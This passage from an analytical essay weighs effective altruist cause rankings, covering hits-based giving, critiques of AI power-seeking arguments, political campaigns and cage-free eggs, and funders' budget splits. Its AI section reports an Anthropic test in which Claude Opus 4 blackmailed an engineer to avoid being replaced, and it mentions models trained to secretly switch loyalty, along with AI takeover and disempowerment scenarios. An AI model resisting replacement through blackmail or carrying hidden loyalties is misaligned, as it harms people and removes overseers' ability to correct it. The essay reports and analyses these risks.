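Future people cannot vote, buy things or campaign, so governments lose no votes by ignoring them and companies earn nothing from them by protecting them. Todd compares them to farm animals, which also depend entirely on the goodwill of others, but adds that future people are even harder to sympathise with. Videos can show people what happens on a factory farm, but not what is lost if a future never happens.

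Diffuse harm to living people poses a milder version of the same problem. They can vote, but if each of them loses only a little, few will organise. A country that reduces a global danger also pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit. Because of these incentives, donors have reason to expect that other funders have left some of the best opportunities among diffuse and distant risks untouched.

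Diffuse, long-lagged risks are not always neglected. The harm from climate change is diffuse and much of it lies decades ahead, but climate projects receive about $1.6 trillion a year. AI risk is becoming less neglected too. Todd points out that many prominent people now take it seriously. AI companies also have commercial reasons to make their products follow instructions, so some of the safety work would happen without donors. Todd has started asking which stranger problems might be where AI safety was in 2015, and his candidates include the moral status of AI systems.

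Low spending can also be a bad sign. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) warned in 2016 that a funder who understands a field only superficially may choose projects that others have rejected for good reasons.

### Accepting that most grants will fail

Even a funder who accepts this case has to choose projects without much evidence that they will work. One answer is hits-based giving, in which the funder expects most grants to achieve little and a few great successes to make up for them. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued in 2011 against taking speculative estimates literally, made the case for this approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He wrote that Open Philanthropy would support even work that was more than 90% likely to fail.

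The current version of Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as equal to one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. But risky projects may often be better, because safe and popular ones usually have funding already, and philanthropists don't have to satisfy voters or shareholders. Coefficient Giving also cites historical successes. The Rockefeller Foundation paid for the crop research behind the Green Revolution, which supposedly saved about a billion people from starvation, and the philanthropist Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill.

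Coefficient Giving applies this approach with some discipline. It wants grantees to have clear goals and good track records, and it considers how much damage a project could do if it went wrong. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and accepts this as a practical reason to choose safer projects in some cases.

A long enough record could show whether risky grants succeed as often as expected. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants like the risky one, estimating that each has a 10% chance of success. If that estimate is right, it should expect about ten successes and 50,000 deaths prevented, at $2,000 each. If the real chance is 1%, it should expect one success, at $20,000 per death prevented, and would have done better to buy malaria nets. If the grants succeed or fail independently, the funder will get three or fewer successes less than 1% of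 the time if the true chance is 10%, and about 98% of the time if it is 1%.

To support hits-based giving, a funder's record would have to include every grant and the forecast made for it. Outsiders would have to be able to confirm the successes and that the money made a difference, and the grants together would have to do more net good than safer ones would have done. The approach would fail if successes were much rarer than forecast or would mostly have happened anyway, or if some grants did enough harm to cancel out the good done by the rest.

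The published evidence is thin. Coefficient Giving names three successes. It supported David Baker's work on protein design, which earned him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and it was the first major funder of the movement to loosen American housing rules. It also backed campaigns that won cage-free pledges from more than 2,700 companies. Its disappointments include research on altering mosquitoes' genes to fight malaria, which has not yet saved lives, and a campaign for pandemic preparedness that failed to secure most of the money it sought. These examples show that big successes happen, but nobody can work out how often without the full list of grants. The historical cases have the same weakness. Open Philanthropy acknowledged possible survivorship bias in them, though it noted that there weren't many comparable philanthropists to choose from.

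None of the three named successes reduced AI risk, and a success there would be hard to recognise. If no catastrophe happens, that could be because a grant prevented one or because none would have happened anyway.

80,000 Hours can at least cite its early warnings about AI. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an October 2026 Economist leader republished by the Hindustan Times, calls the movement's record of predicting rapid AI progress impressive. That record is good evidence that its members can spot important problems early, but little evidence of whether their money has made those problems smaller. The leader also argues that effective altruists helped start OpenAI and Anthropic because they feared AI, and probably sped up its development by adding competitors.

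### How likely AI is to seek power

If the chance of an AI catastrophe is much lower than 80,000 Hours believes, its ranking could be wrong even if the rest of its argument is right. The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that one of the main reasons for expecting such a catastrophe is weak. According to that argument, power helps with almost any goal, so capable AI systems will tend to seek it and may end up taking it from humanity.

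Thorstad objects that this treats three different claims as one. Power may be useful for most goals, but it does not follow that most agents will pursue it, let alone pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money is useful to nearly everyone, yet most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law. Predicting catastrophe requires the third claim, which in turn requires that AI systems place very little value on human control.

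Defenders often reply that training can produce goals nobody intended. Researchers trained one program to open chests with keys, and it learned to collect keys and ignore the chests. Thorstad answers that such examples mostly come from simple systems, while language models understand a great deal about what people want. OpenAI's GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it gave sensible moral reasons.

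There are also mathematical arguments, the best known from Alexander Turner and colleagues in 2021. In a simplified example, an agent can shut down, which leaves it in one state for ever, or stay on and settle in any of four others. If the highest reward is equally likely to be in any of the five, staying on is best four times out of five. Thorstad replies by adding "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can never leave, in which it does things like counting sheep. By the same counting, most agents would go there, so a designer could make them safe by offering it. If a clever agent would treat Dreamland as no different from being switched off, then we cannot predict much about its behaviour from the number of states. Training also does not choose goals at random. Most people are unlikely to harm an old lady, even though there are many ways to harm her and only a few to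 help her across the road.

Defenders have a good answer to the point about moral understanding: a model may know an action is wrong and do it anyway. Todd cites a test in which Anthropic gave its model Claude Opus 4 emails saying it would soon be replaced, and others implying that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model used the affair as blackmail about 90% of the time, in one case after writing that this was "risky and unethical". The situation was artificial, and researchers disagree about why models behave this way, but evidence from outside such experiments has grown. The Economist's leader says that many recent safety incidents resemble scenarios that effective altruists described years ago, and that on 28 September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release a new model that had seemed too dangerous in testing. Such incidents fall far short of an AI system trying to disempower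 humanity, but they make a polite answer from GPT-4o much less reassuring.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) partly defends the theory against an earlier version of the critique, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024). Tarsney models agents with randomly chosen goals and finds that power is useful for most of them. But it is often impossible to tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing what it wants, so the result has little predictive value. It has more for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. Joe Carlsmith, one of the best-known defenders of the power-seeking argument, makes the compatible point in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024) that the classic arguments rely heavily on the assumption that AI could take over very easily and in many ways. The danger therefore depends largely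 on how far AI outstrips human defences, and on whether developers can give it safe goals first. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne call the record of existing methods for giving AI safe goals "uninspiring".

Thorstad criticises arguments but does not offer a probability. Suppose his criticisms persuaded someone to lower their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. That would still be five times the figure that Greaves and MacAskill used. But it would reduce Todd's estimate of AI's advantage over global health from 100-fold to tenfold, too small a gap for 80,000 Hours to be reasonably confident in the ranking. Surveys of AI researchers can't fully restore that confidence, since some respondents may have relied on the disputed arguments. However, Thorstad's criticisms do not apply to the danger that people will use obedient AI to seize power or make weapons, and 80,000 Hours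 considers such power seizures about as pressing as loss of control.

### Whether a large scale hides a guess about tractability

The Economist's leader objects that extinction is so terrible that even a small chance of it overwhelms present needs in this kind of arithmetic, and that the margins of error are huge. This is a serious problem for estimates of tractability, because nobody has to defend a guess that doesn't change the ranking. On Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate, AI work beats malaria nets by a factor of 40 trillion, so their guess that $1 billion would prevent 1% of AI catastrophes could be a trillion times too high and AI would still come first.

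A defender can reply with the restricted estimate, which makes AI 4,000 times better than nets. If $1 billion prevented only 0.01% of catastrophes, AI would still be 40 times better, and if the risk were also ten times lower, it would be four times better. The comparison is much closer on this estimate, so the guess about tractability matters and critics can dispute it. Greaves and MacAskill add that a funder unsure what works can pay for research to find out, which could be very valuable if later funders act on the results.

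This is a good reply to the charge that the guess is hidden, but it gives no evidence for the guess. Todd admits that experts disagree radically about what to do. Some think making advanced AI safe is close to impossible with current methods, and that the only solution is to stop building it. Todd finds it plausible that 10,000 determined people could reduce the risk by 1%, but no past result shows that they could.

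The reply also assumes that the work helps at least a little. If an AI safety grant speeds up the race between companies, its tractability is negative, and the more future people there are, the more harm it does. A donor therefore needs some reason, beyond any estimate of scale, to think that a particular project will reduce the risk.

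## The case that marginal methods misjudge political problems

GiveWell and 80,000 Hours disagree about how much evidence a donor needs, but both try to estimate what the next dollar would achieve. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, argue that this works for bed nets but fails for much political and social change. They say cost-effectiveness estimates assume that benefits rise smoothly with spending, as when slightly more money for nets protects slightly more children. But slightly more money for a campaign to change a law may achieve nothing until the campaign has enough support for the law to pass.

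### Benefits that come in lumps

Côté and Steuwer call the method they criticise "myopic marginalism". An evaluator using it works out what a charity's past spending achieved, either by dividing total benefits by total costs or, better, by comparing the latest rise in benefits with the latest rise in costs. The evaluator then assumes that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one.

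Their simplest example is a farmer whose field has rocks that are each too heavy for one person to move but light enough for two. If she tried one worker, saw no rock move and concluded that a second would be useless too, the rocks would never be cleared. She needs to consider what two workers could do together.

Economists can divide the credit in such cases with the Shapley value, which averages what each person adds over every order in which the people could have arrived. If moving a rock takes two people, whoever arrives second adds the whole result. Each person is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit. But the calculation requires knowing what every possible group could have achieved, and political campaigners rarely know that.

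Marginal methods can also misjudge campaigns to change social norms. In some communities, female genital mutilation persists because men refuse to marry women who have not undergone it, so a family that abandons the practice alone harms its daughter's prospects. Once enough families have stopped, that penalty disappears and the rest have good reason to stop too. A campaign's early successes may therefore leave the people it persuades worse off, and one later success may bring nearly all of the benefit. Footbinding in China lasted for a thousand years and ended within a generation after a large enough minority gave it up. An evaluator who measured the effects of the campaign against footbinding shortly before that point would have rated the campaign nearly worthless.

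A project that yields nothing until it is complete causes little trouble for marginal methods when its size is known. A water treatment plant provides no clean water until the whole plant is paid for, but engineers can estimate what it will cost. Nobody can say in advance how many families must abandon a custom before the rest follow, and experience with one custom in one country may be a poor guide to others.

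Côté and Steuwer reject the objection that donors should support what works and leave unproven campaigns alone. They argue that a test that would miss a successful campaign's effects gives little reason to think a campaign is failing. They accept that a donor may reasonably prefer a well-understood benefit to a poorly understood one, but deny that every donor must. If all donors always made that choice, the money would go to health and income and never to liberty and justice. Côté and Steuwer conclude that nobody can reliably rank GiveWell's charities against a group such as Girls Not Brides, which campaigns against child marriage, and that donors may support either.

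The critics' description of the method is somewhat unfair to GiveWell, which models death rates, coverage and other funders' behaviour separately instead of simply projecting past results. They are criticising evaluations of anti-poverty charities, but their objection also applies to rankings of whole causes, which usually assume smooth logarithmic returns.

### The older complaint about charity and politics

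Critics have long objected that charity treats symptoms without changing the institutions that cause them. Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, cites Paul Gomberg's charge that private giving "promotes political quietism". Lechterman (2020), in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem*, finds similar views in Wollstonecraft, Kant and Marx, and argues that recent work on development strengthens them. Some countries with climates that suit malaria have no epidemic because their institutions work. The World Health Organization credited government policy when it declared Paraguay free of malaria in 2018. Free services from abroad may also reduce the pressure on a government to provide its own. Crary (2024), in *Open to Debate*, adds that effective altruism reinforces the status quo because it rarely recommends social change, and that this partly explains its success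 in attracting money.

This complaint is about donors' aims, while Côté and Steuwer criticise how donors calculate. Their criticism would apply even to a donor whose only aim was to change institutions.

Defenders have a good answer to the older complaint. Effective altruism tells people to do the most good they can, which includes pursuing systemic change wherever that would do the most good. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the Wharton business school, is the best-known proponent of this reply. He also doubts that individuals can often count on enough others to join a large political effort. Knowledge at Wharton illustrates his position with a battlefield doctor, who should treat a wounded soldier instead of just protesting against the war.

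Freiman imagines hundreds of children drowning in a lake while volunteers build a fence around it. There may already be enough builders, or too few even with one more. Either way, a newcomer would make no difference by joining them and should save individual children instead. Freiman also thinks critics have to show that political work would do better. By his figures, $2 billion given through GiveWell will save more than 200,000 lives, and nobody has produced comparable evidence for a campaign against capitalism.

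Lechterman answers that a large enough gain can justify a low chance of success. He points to China's agricultural reforms, which observers credit with lifting 800 million people out of poverty. The example shows how large the gains from better institutions can be, but it is a single success chosen in hindsight, and outside donors did not fund it.

Berkey's reply is right about the movement's principles, but it doesn't explain how a donor could tell when systemic change does the most good. Freiman's example avoids this difficulty by assuming that one more builder makes no difference. Real donors seldom know whether their contribution will make a difference, so they have to estimate the chance that it will be decisive.

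### A law with an unknown price

Suppose a new law would save 1 million life-years, but it will pass only if its supporters raise enough money before the vote. The amount needed is unknown, and is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $100 million.

Each $1 million then has a 1% chance of deciding the vote. Its expected benefit is 1% of 1 million life-years, or 10,000 life-years, at $100 each. If a hundred donors gave $1 million each, only one gift would be decisive, but every donor could still compare $100 with the roughly $60 per life-year implied by the figure that 80,000 Hours cites for the best health charities. The benefit still comes all at once, but because nobody knows which gift will secure it, the expected benefit rises smoothly with spending, and marginal reasoning works after all.

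The philosopher Alexander Dietz suggested Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign as an example of something that effective altruists could have made succeed only by acting together. Broi replies in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* that Clinton might have won without their money or lost with all of it, so a donor had no reason to think that one gift was useless and all the gifts together decisive. The sensible estimate was that each gift slightly raised her chance of winning.

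The same reasoning can produce the logarithmic returns usually assumed in cause rankings. Suppose the required sum lies between $1 million and $100 million, and each doubling of the budget within that range is equally likely to reach it. Each doubling adds about 15 percentage points to the chance of securing the law, however large the budget already is. Expected returns can therefore follow a smooth curve even though the law passes all at once, provided that donors' uncertainty about the required sum is spread over a range of amounts.

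Now suppose everyone knows that passing the law takes $80 million and that its supporters have raised $20 million. Another $1 million achieves nothing by itself, so a donor with that amount who expects nobody else to give should buy bed nets. A donor with $60 million could get the law passed, at $60 per life-year, and should treat the whole amount as a single purchase. If that donor judged each million separately, the first $59 million would look worthless and the last million would seem to buy life-years at $1 each.

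Many real campaigns fall between these two cases. The value of a donation then depends on how unsure the donor is about the gap between the sum required and the sum others will give. Suppose the law needs between $75 million and $85 million, and there is a 20% chance that other donations will total an amount in that range. An extra $1 million then has about a 2% chance of being decisive, which makes it worth about 20,000 life-years. The same $1 million is worth nothing if other donors are certain to stop at $30 million.

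The expected-value reply therefore works for campaigns that might be close to winning. When a campaign is clearly far short of what it needs, only a funder rich enough to close the gap, or a group of donors who can commit together, avoids the problem.

Côté and Steuwer would object to the probabilities. They think that for some tipping points, people know only that the number of people needed lies somewhere between one and everybody. This ignorance greatly affects the result. If the upper limit in the first example were $1 billion instead of $100 million, each $1 million would have a 0.1% chance of carrying the vote, and a life-year would cost $1,000.

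Failure is hard to interpret too. Suppose the supporters in the first example have spent $50 million without success and can keep trying. The required sum must then be in the upper half of the range, so the next $1 million has a 2% chance of being decisive instead of 1%. An evaluator who projected past returns would score the same campaign at zero, and a pessimist might decide that no amount of money will be enough. Expected value is still a reasonable way to choose, but here it depends on a guess about the threshold, and past results do little to improve that guess until somebody wins.

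### Getting donors to move together

Even donors who share a goal can miss a large success because each reasons alone. Broi describes two donors who can each support either a systemic project or an ordinary charity. If both choose the systemic project, they do 2 units of good. If both choose the charity, they do 1. If they split, the systemic project fails for lack of money and the charity does 0.6. A donor who expects the other to support the charity should do the same, so they may both keep funding the charity even though the systemic project would do twice as much good.

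Effective altruists can talk to each other, and Broi sees nothing in their principles to stop them from agreeing on the better option. But he thinks some of their working habits could hide that option from them. Researchers commonly assume diminishing returns and advise people to take the easiest opportunities first. Under that assumption, nobody needs to add up what all the donors could achieve together, or to save this year's money for a larger push later.

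Taking the easy opportunities could also make systemic change harder. When a charity offers a better service than the state, the people who were best at lobbying the government may switch to the charity and stop complaining. Broi claims only that effective altruists might not notice a great systemic project, not that they have missed one.

Freiman proposes a practical solution, the dominant assurance contract. A donor pledges $5,000 to a campaign but pays only if total pledges reach a target, say $10 million. If they fall short, the donor keeps the $5,000 and receives a $200 bonus. Someone who expects the campaign to fail can therefore pledge and expect to have $5,200 to give to another charity. Someone who thinks it is close to the target has an even better reason to pledge.

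The contract has limits. Somebody has to pay the bonuses, which would come to $200,000 if 1,000 people pledged and the campaign missed its target. The organiser must also know roughly how much the campaign needs, which rules out many of Côté and Steuwer's cases. And political opponents can see the target and raise their spending in response.

Lumpiness should matter less to a large funder such as Coefficient Giving than to people who give $5,000, because it can pay for much of a campaign by itself and support it for years. Coefficient Giving has done this for the movement against caged hens, one of the best-measured campaigns for institutional change.

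### Cage-free eggs as a test

Campaigners use negotiation and the threat of bad publicity to get food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Gains come in large steps, since one decision by a large company can affect millions of birds. One win can also lead to others. McDonald's agreed to go cage-free in 2015, and a series of companies followed.

Rethink Priorities' *Corporate campaigns affect 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar* covers promises that all charities won in all countries from 2005 to 2018. The table gives its main inputs for hens. The ranges are the researcher's own 90% confidence intervals and rely on a good deal of guesswork.

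| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Hens kept out of cages at any one time if companies keep every promise | 240–390 million |
| Share of the promised change that will happen | 48–84% |
| Years for which the campaigns make a difference | 4–36 (mean 15) |
| Cost | $36–84 million |

Using the middle of the other three ranges and the mean of 15 years gives about 50 hen-years per dollar. The range in the title, 9 to 120, is wider and also includes campaigns for chickens raised for meat. Animal Charity Evaluators' *What is the effect of cage-free corporate outreach on egg-laying hens' welfare* (2023) finds that estimates vary widely and that it is unclear which are most accurate, but concludes that at least nine hen-years per dollar is likely.

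Rethink Priorities treated the whole movement as one project because work in one year led to wins in later years, and several charities often influenced the same company. This is close to Côté and Steuwer's recommendation to ask what a coalition achieves. The result is therefore an average, and Rethink Priorities cautions that it does not show what an additional dollar would do.

An estimate for one charity in one year can give a very different impression. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that The Humane League, one of the leading campaign groups, spared the equivalent of about 57 animal-years of suffering per dollar during most of 2016. Norowitz points out that 2016 was an unusual year for wins in the United States, and that the estimate leaves out the groundwork done in earlier years.

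Even the total cost depends on which spending the analyst counts. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) estimated that cage-free campaigns had cost about $2.5 million in total. Rethink Priorities puts spending related to corporate campaigns from 2005 to 2015 at $17–38 million, including undercover investigations of farms, though its own researcher thinks this range is probably too high. The range excludes $25.7 million that campaigners spent on three state ballot initiatives, although a campaigner at the Humane Society of the United States told Rethink Priorities that laws and company promises each make the other more likely. It also excludes the future cost of making companies keep their promises, which the charity Compassion in World Farming expects to equal the cost of winning them.

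Dividing the credit between groups is harder still. The Humane League's *Cost-effectiveness of THL's corporate cage-free campaigns* estimates that each dollar the group spent from 2015 to 2024 spared about two hens. The calculation multiplies the number of hens covered by promises the group worked on by the share of each promise that companies have fulfilled and by the group's share of the credit, then divides by the group's costs. Mills and Sweeney (2025) explain in *It Only Takes 50 Cents* that the group set its share at 50% because it had played a bigger role in some wins than in others. A share of 25% would halve the estimate to about one hen per dollar. The Humane League has not published the underlying data because it fears people would misinterpret it, so outsiders cannot check how reasonable the 50% is.

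Analysts also disagree about what would have happened without the campaigns. The Humane League assumes that hens had almost no chance of leaving their cages without activists. Rethink Priorities cites an earlier estimate that The Humane League's campaigns brought changes forward by only one year on average, assuming the other groups had carried on. Rethink Priorities' own average for the whole movement is 15 years. Much of the difference probably arises because the first estimate covers one group and the second covers all of them. Removing one group from a crowded movement may change little even though removing the whole movement would change a great deal. If each group claimed only what its own absence would have changed, the claims could add up to far less than the groups achieved together.

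Despite these disputes, the share of American laying hens that were cage-free rose from about 6% at the start of 2016 to about 20% in June 2019, and Mills and Sweeney's organisation reported 45.7% in July 2025. Egg producers in an earlier survey had predicted an average of 43% for 2025. Companies have still broken or delayed many promises, since keeping all of them would require 62% to 80% of hens to be cage-free by 2026. Another jump may follow. Rethink Priorities suggests that once most buyers refuse eggs from caged hens, producers may stop building cages, and companies that promised nothing would switch too.

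The campaigns are good evidence that a donor can use ordinary cost-effectiveness reasoning on institutional change, at least within wide margins. But they were unusually suitable for it. By the end of 2018 campaigners had won more than 1,400 separate promises, so a surprise at one company hardly affected the total. Hens are easy to count, and many companies report their progress. Open Philanthropy chose these campaigns for its first farm animal grants, $2.5 million over two years to three groups, partly because they already had a strong record, so it did not have to guess whether such campaigns could work at all.

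### AI risks that depend on power and institutions

AI policy has far fewer separate targets, because a handful of companies and governments make most of the important decisions. Some of the most serious dangers come from the balance of power between them.

One danger is that a small group uses AI to take control. Dictators today need the loyalty of many people in the armed forces. If AI systems ran most of a country's military, Todd argues, one person could in theory command it alone. AI that speeds up research could also turn a company's or country's six-month lead into the equivalent of six years. A developer might also train a model to secretly switch its political loyalty at a chosen time. An AI system that follows instructions perfectly would not prevent any of this, and could make it easier.

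Competition creates other dangers. A company that spends more of its computing power on safety has less for building better models, so it risks falling behind. States risk falling behind too, and Todd suggests that Russia might threaten to attack first if it expected the United States to gain a permanent lead through AI.

People could also lose influence gradually, without a coup or a rebellion by machines. Kulveit and colleagues call this gradual disempowerment in their 2025 paper of that name. Todd compares it to countries that live on oil revenue, where the government often treats people worse because it doesn't need their work. If AI and robots produced most of the world's wealth, every government could be in that position. A country that kept people in charge of military decisions might lose to one that let faster machines decide. Todd knows of no convincing proposal to prevent this.

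These problems resemble Côté and Steuwer's harmful customs, because anyone who shows restraint alone may be worse off. Suppose a safety rule protects the public only if four competing companies all adopt it. If each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing, the chance that all four do is about 6%. A grant that raises one company's chance to 60% increases the overall chance by 1.25 percentage points. If the other three were each 90% likely to agree, the same grant would increase it by more than 7 points.

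The grant does nearly six times as much good when other people's work has almost succeeded as it does earlier, although the earlier grant would score higher on neglectedness. The first grants may even do harm if they slow the most careful company and let a reckless one take the lead.

If all four companies did agree, nobody could say which grant was responsible, because each company's consent was necessary and an election, an accident or a newspaper investigation might have influenced them more than any donor did. The benefit would also be a catastrophe that did not happen, which cannot be counted the way hens can. A donor can still estimate the probabilities and choose by expected value, but should do so for a whole set of grants, since the value of each depends on the others.

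### What AI policy funders can use as evidence

Funders of political work often have to judge the organisation instead of its results. Lechterman discusses a campaign by the charity Oxfam that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. The philosopher Peter Singer estimated the campaign's return at 580% in one year. Lechterman attributes the success to decades in which Oxfam built its reputation, expertise and local partnerships, none of which appear in the campaign's budget. The return would be much less impressive if the government's next budget reversed the policy.

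The political scientist Steven Teles, whose work Lechterman uses, thinks political funders should pay for such capacity. He argues that from the 1970s to the 2000s, liberal foundations in the United States became preoccupied with measurable results, while conservative ones built organisations that could survive defeats and adapt. He believes this helps explain why conservatives came to dominate the public agenda. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only two movements in one country, and many other things helped conservatives in those years.

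Much of the public evidence for AI grants is of this kind, including grantees' track records and the number of researchers that Coefficient Giving's programmes have trained. Todd says that many of the people 80,000 Hours advised before 2020 now lead teams working on AI risks. Côté and Steuwer would approve of some of these signs, because they advise donors to look for well-run, transparent groups that meet the goals they set and have a plausible route from those goals to the change they want. An AI policy funder could also check whether lawmakers used a group's proposals and whether the resulting rules survived a change of government.

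Such evidence helps a funder find competent groups, but it is a much weaker guide to whether their policies would make the world safer. Confining the most powerful AI to a few closely supervised companies, for example, might make it harder for terrorists to build weapons but easier for those companies or their government to seize power. If a policy is wrong, a competent group that backs it does more damage than an incompetent one.

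Critics also question whether rich donors should have this influence. Lechterman describes how a few large foundations, including the Gates and Walton foundations, spent nearly two decades promoting their own plan for American schools. Well-funded effective altruists could likewise drown out people who reasonably disagree with them. Crary complains that the movement already shapes policy with little accountability, and that some of its funders are racing to build the technology they call a threat to humanity. The objection is especially awkward for work on concentrated power, because donors who buy influence over the rules are exercising some of that power themselves.

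Comparisons of causes omit some political work. American law forbids charities to support or oppose candidates and limits their lobbying, so a charitable foundation can fund research on an AI policy but not the campaign of a candidate who would vote for that policy. Rethink Priorities leaves political giving out of its comparison of causes. Individual donors may give to candidates, but they have to judge for themselves how such a gift compares with buying malaria nets.

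## The case for dividing the money or comparing everything in one model

A donor who is partly persuaded by each of these positions still has to decide how much money to give to malaria and how much to AI. The positions differ on whose welfare counts and how far to trust weak evidence, as well as on the facts, so better data would not settle the question. Coefficient Giving divides its money among several worldviews, which are sets of moral and empirical assumptions that each favour different causes. Rethink Priorities has instead built a model that scores malaria nets, campaigns for hens and AI policy grants on one scale.

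### Backing several worldviews at once

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews. One favours measurable gains in wellbeing, often for the world's poorest people. Another favours preventing unlikely but extreme catastrophes. A third emphasises scientific and technological progress, whose benefits compound, and the fourth emphasises animal welfare.

The alternative to dividing the money is to give all of it to the likeliest or highest-stakes worldview. Investors diversify partly to avoid ruin, but philanthropists cannot go bankrupt by failing to help anyone. Coefficient Giving therefore accepts that philanthropists can take larger risks than investors and should not diversify just to reduce risk.

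One of its reasons for dividing the money anyway is that returns diminish within each worldview. Suppose a funder can split its budget equally among ten worldviews or put it all behind the best one, and that giving a worldview ten times as much money does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 unit under each of the others, splitting the money produces 14 units and concentrating it produces 10.

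But this argument fails if one worldview is much better than the others. In the same example, concentrating the money does more good than dividing it if the best worldview is more than nine times as good as the others. Todd estimates that AI work is plausibly 100 times as valuable as global health. Under logarithmic returns, spending on AI risk would have to grow 100-fold before the next dollar did as much good in global health.

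Coefficient Giving relies more on the philosophical claim that some moral outlooks are incommensurable, meaning that no shared scale can measure them. One person may care most about the bonds between people living today, while another adds up the welfare of all sentient beings over millions of years. They disagree about what kind of thing matters, so measuring everything in lives saved would misrepresent at least one of their views. If that is right, the figure of 100 gives a funder much less reason to concentrate on AI, because the figure depends on one scale. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that the claim is controversial.

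A funder without a common scale still has to decide how much money to give each worldview. Coefficient Giving generally bases the amounts on how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no "precise formula". The split depends partly on how the funder counts worldviews. If a funder that divided its money equally among four worldviews began treating scientific progress as part of global health, it would have three worldviews and give each a third instead of a quarter.

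Any split also seems to imply how much one cause's results are worth relative to the other's. Suppose the last $100 million for health saves 1 million life-years, and the last $100 million for AI work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points. A funder that will not move money in either direction acts as if the two results were worth about the same. Coefficient Giving could answer that it has found no reason to move the money, which is different from judging the results equal. That answer is coherent, but it would support almost any other split just as well.

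Diversification also has practical benefits. An organisation that already works in a field can expand there quickly if its views change, and lessons from one field can improve work in another. These are good reasons to keep a competent team in each field, but a fairly small share of the budget might be enough for that. These reasons apply to large organisations, and Coefficient Giving thinks smaller donors, and anyone with strong convictions, can sensibly concentrate on one area.

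### What Coefficient Giving did in 2026

In December 2025 Coefficient Giving committed $175 million to GiveWell's recommendations for 2026, which it expected to be a little over 10% of its giving that year (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). On 23 July 2026 it raised the commitment to $1 billion. *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) describes this as a one-off surge that will nearly double the total Coefficient Giving had committed to those recommendations over the previous decade.

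At the same time, it cut its funding bar for global health and wellbeing from about 2,000 to about 1,000 times the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A health programme at the new bar saves a year of healthy life for $100, compared with $50 at the old bar.

The main reason was that Coefficient Giving expects more money in future from Good Ventures (the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz) and from other funders. As more funders pay for similar programmes, the cheapest opportunities will be funded quickly and saving a life will cost more. Charities also need time to hire staff and enter new regions before they can use much larger sums. Good Ventures has also long wanted to spend faster.

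AI was a secondary reason. If people manage the transition safely, transformative AI could make the world so much richer that there is less need for global health aid. A funder with a fixed health budget then has reason to spend it sooner. This argument affects when to spend the health budget, but not how large it should be relative to the AI budget. Coefficient Giving is also expanding its AI work rapidly because of the same expectation.

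Much of the extra health money went through GiveWell because Coefficient Giving wants the two organisations' bars to match. If one bar is higher, the same money does more good when moved towards that organisation. Coefficient Giving calculates that its new bar is about 4.5 on GiveWell's scale, while GiveWell's own bar is 6. On these figures GiveWell's weakest grants do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants.

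The conversion itself is uncertain. To estimate it, the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants. In 2025 they nearly agreed on GiveWell's grants, which Coefficient Giving rated 1.11 times as highly as GiveWell did. But Coefficient Giving's estimates for its own grants, many of them for policy and research, were about three times GiveWell's. Weighting both teams equally, Coefficient Giving adopted an overall adjustment of 1.6, up from 1.18 in 2022. That revision was about as large as the present gap between the bars. So even within global health, a funder's choice between two grants can depend on how much it trusts guesses about political work.

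Coefficient Giving had other reasons for choosing GiveWell. Delegating the money takes little staff time, and programmes that deliver health products are easier to expand than advocacy or research. GiveWell's work also has stronger feedback loops than many of the areas Coefficient Giving funds.

In the announcement, two staff members, Alexander and Otis, disagree on two points. They expect transformative AI to arrive at different times. Alexander also sees some extra value in GiveWell's grants as a modest form of worldview diversification, because they are safer and better evidenced than Coefficient Giving's riskier grants. Otis thinks the comparison of funding bars already accounts for these benefits. Otis would be right if the scores discounted weak evidence correctly. The threefold disagreement over policy and research grants is a reason to doubt that they do, though it does not show how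 much extra GiveWell should receive.

### Why Rethink Priorities built a model

Rethink Priorities surveyed prioritisation work in 2025 and found that only 2% of it compared interventions across causes, while 89% compared options within one cause. The 2% amounted to about four full-time researchers out of 222, and more than three of those four worked at Rethink Priorities.

Some of the classifications are debatable. Rethink Priorities counted all five of 80,000 Hours' researchers as working within one cause because 80,000 Hours had decided to concentrate on AI. Counting them by their earlier work would barely change the 2%. The figures measure staff time, and a few people could in principle do all the comparing that donors need. But Marcus Davis observes in *Introducing Rethink Priorities’ Cross-Cause Prioritization Series* that no group like GiveWell compares health, animals and AI risk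 directly, and that people often make these large decisions by intuition.

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities, which Davis leads, launched the Cross-Cause Fund, which pools donations and uses a model to divide them among eight other funds. Two of these work on global health (GiveWell's All Grants Fund and the Lead Exposure Action Fund) and three on animal welfare. The other three are Longview Philanthropy's funds for AI safety and nuclear weapons policy, and Sentinel Bio, which works on biological risks.

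### How the model turns estimates into a split

At its launch the model worked as follows:

1. Researchers estimate what the next dollar achieves at each fund, in units that suit its work. For health funds these are life-years saved, years of disability averted and doublings of one person's income for a year. For animal funds they are years of suffering averted for each species, and for funds that work on catastrophes they are expected life-years saved.
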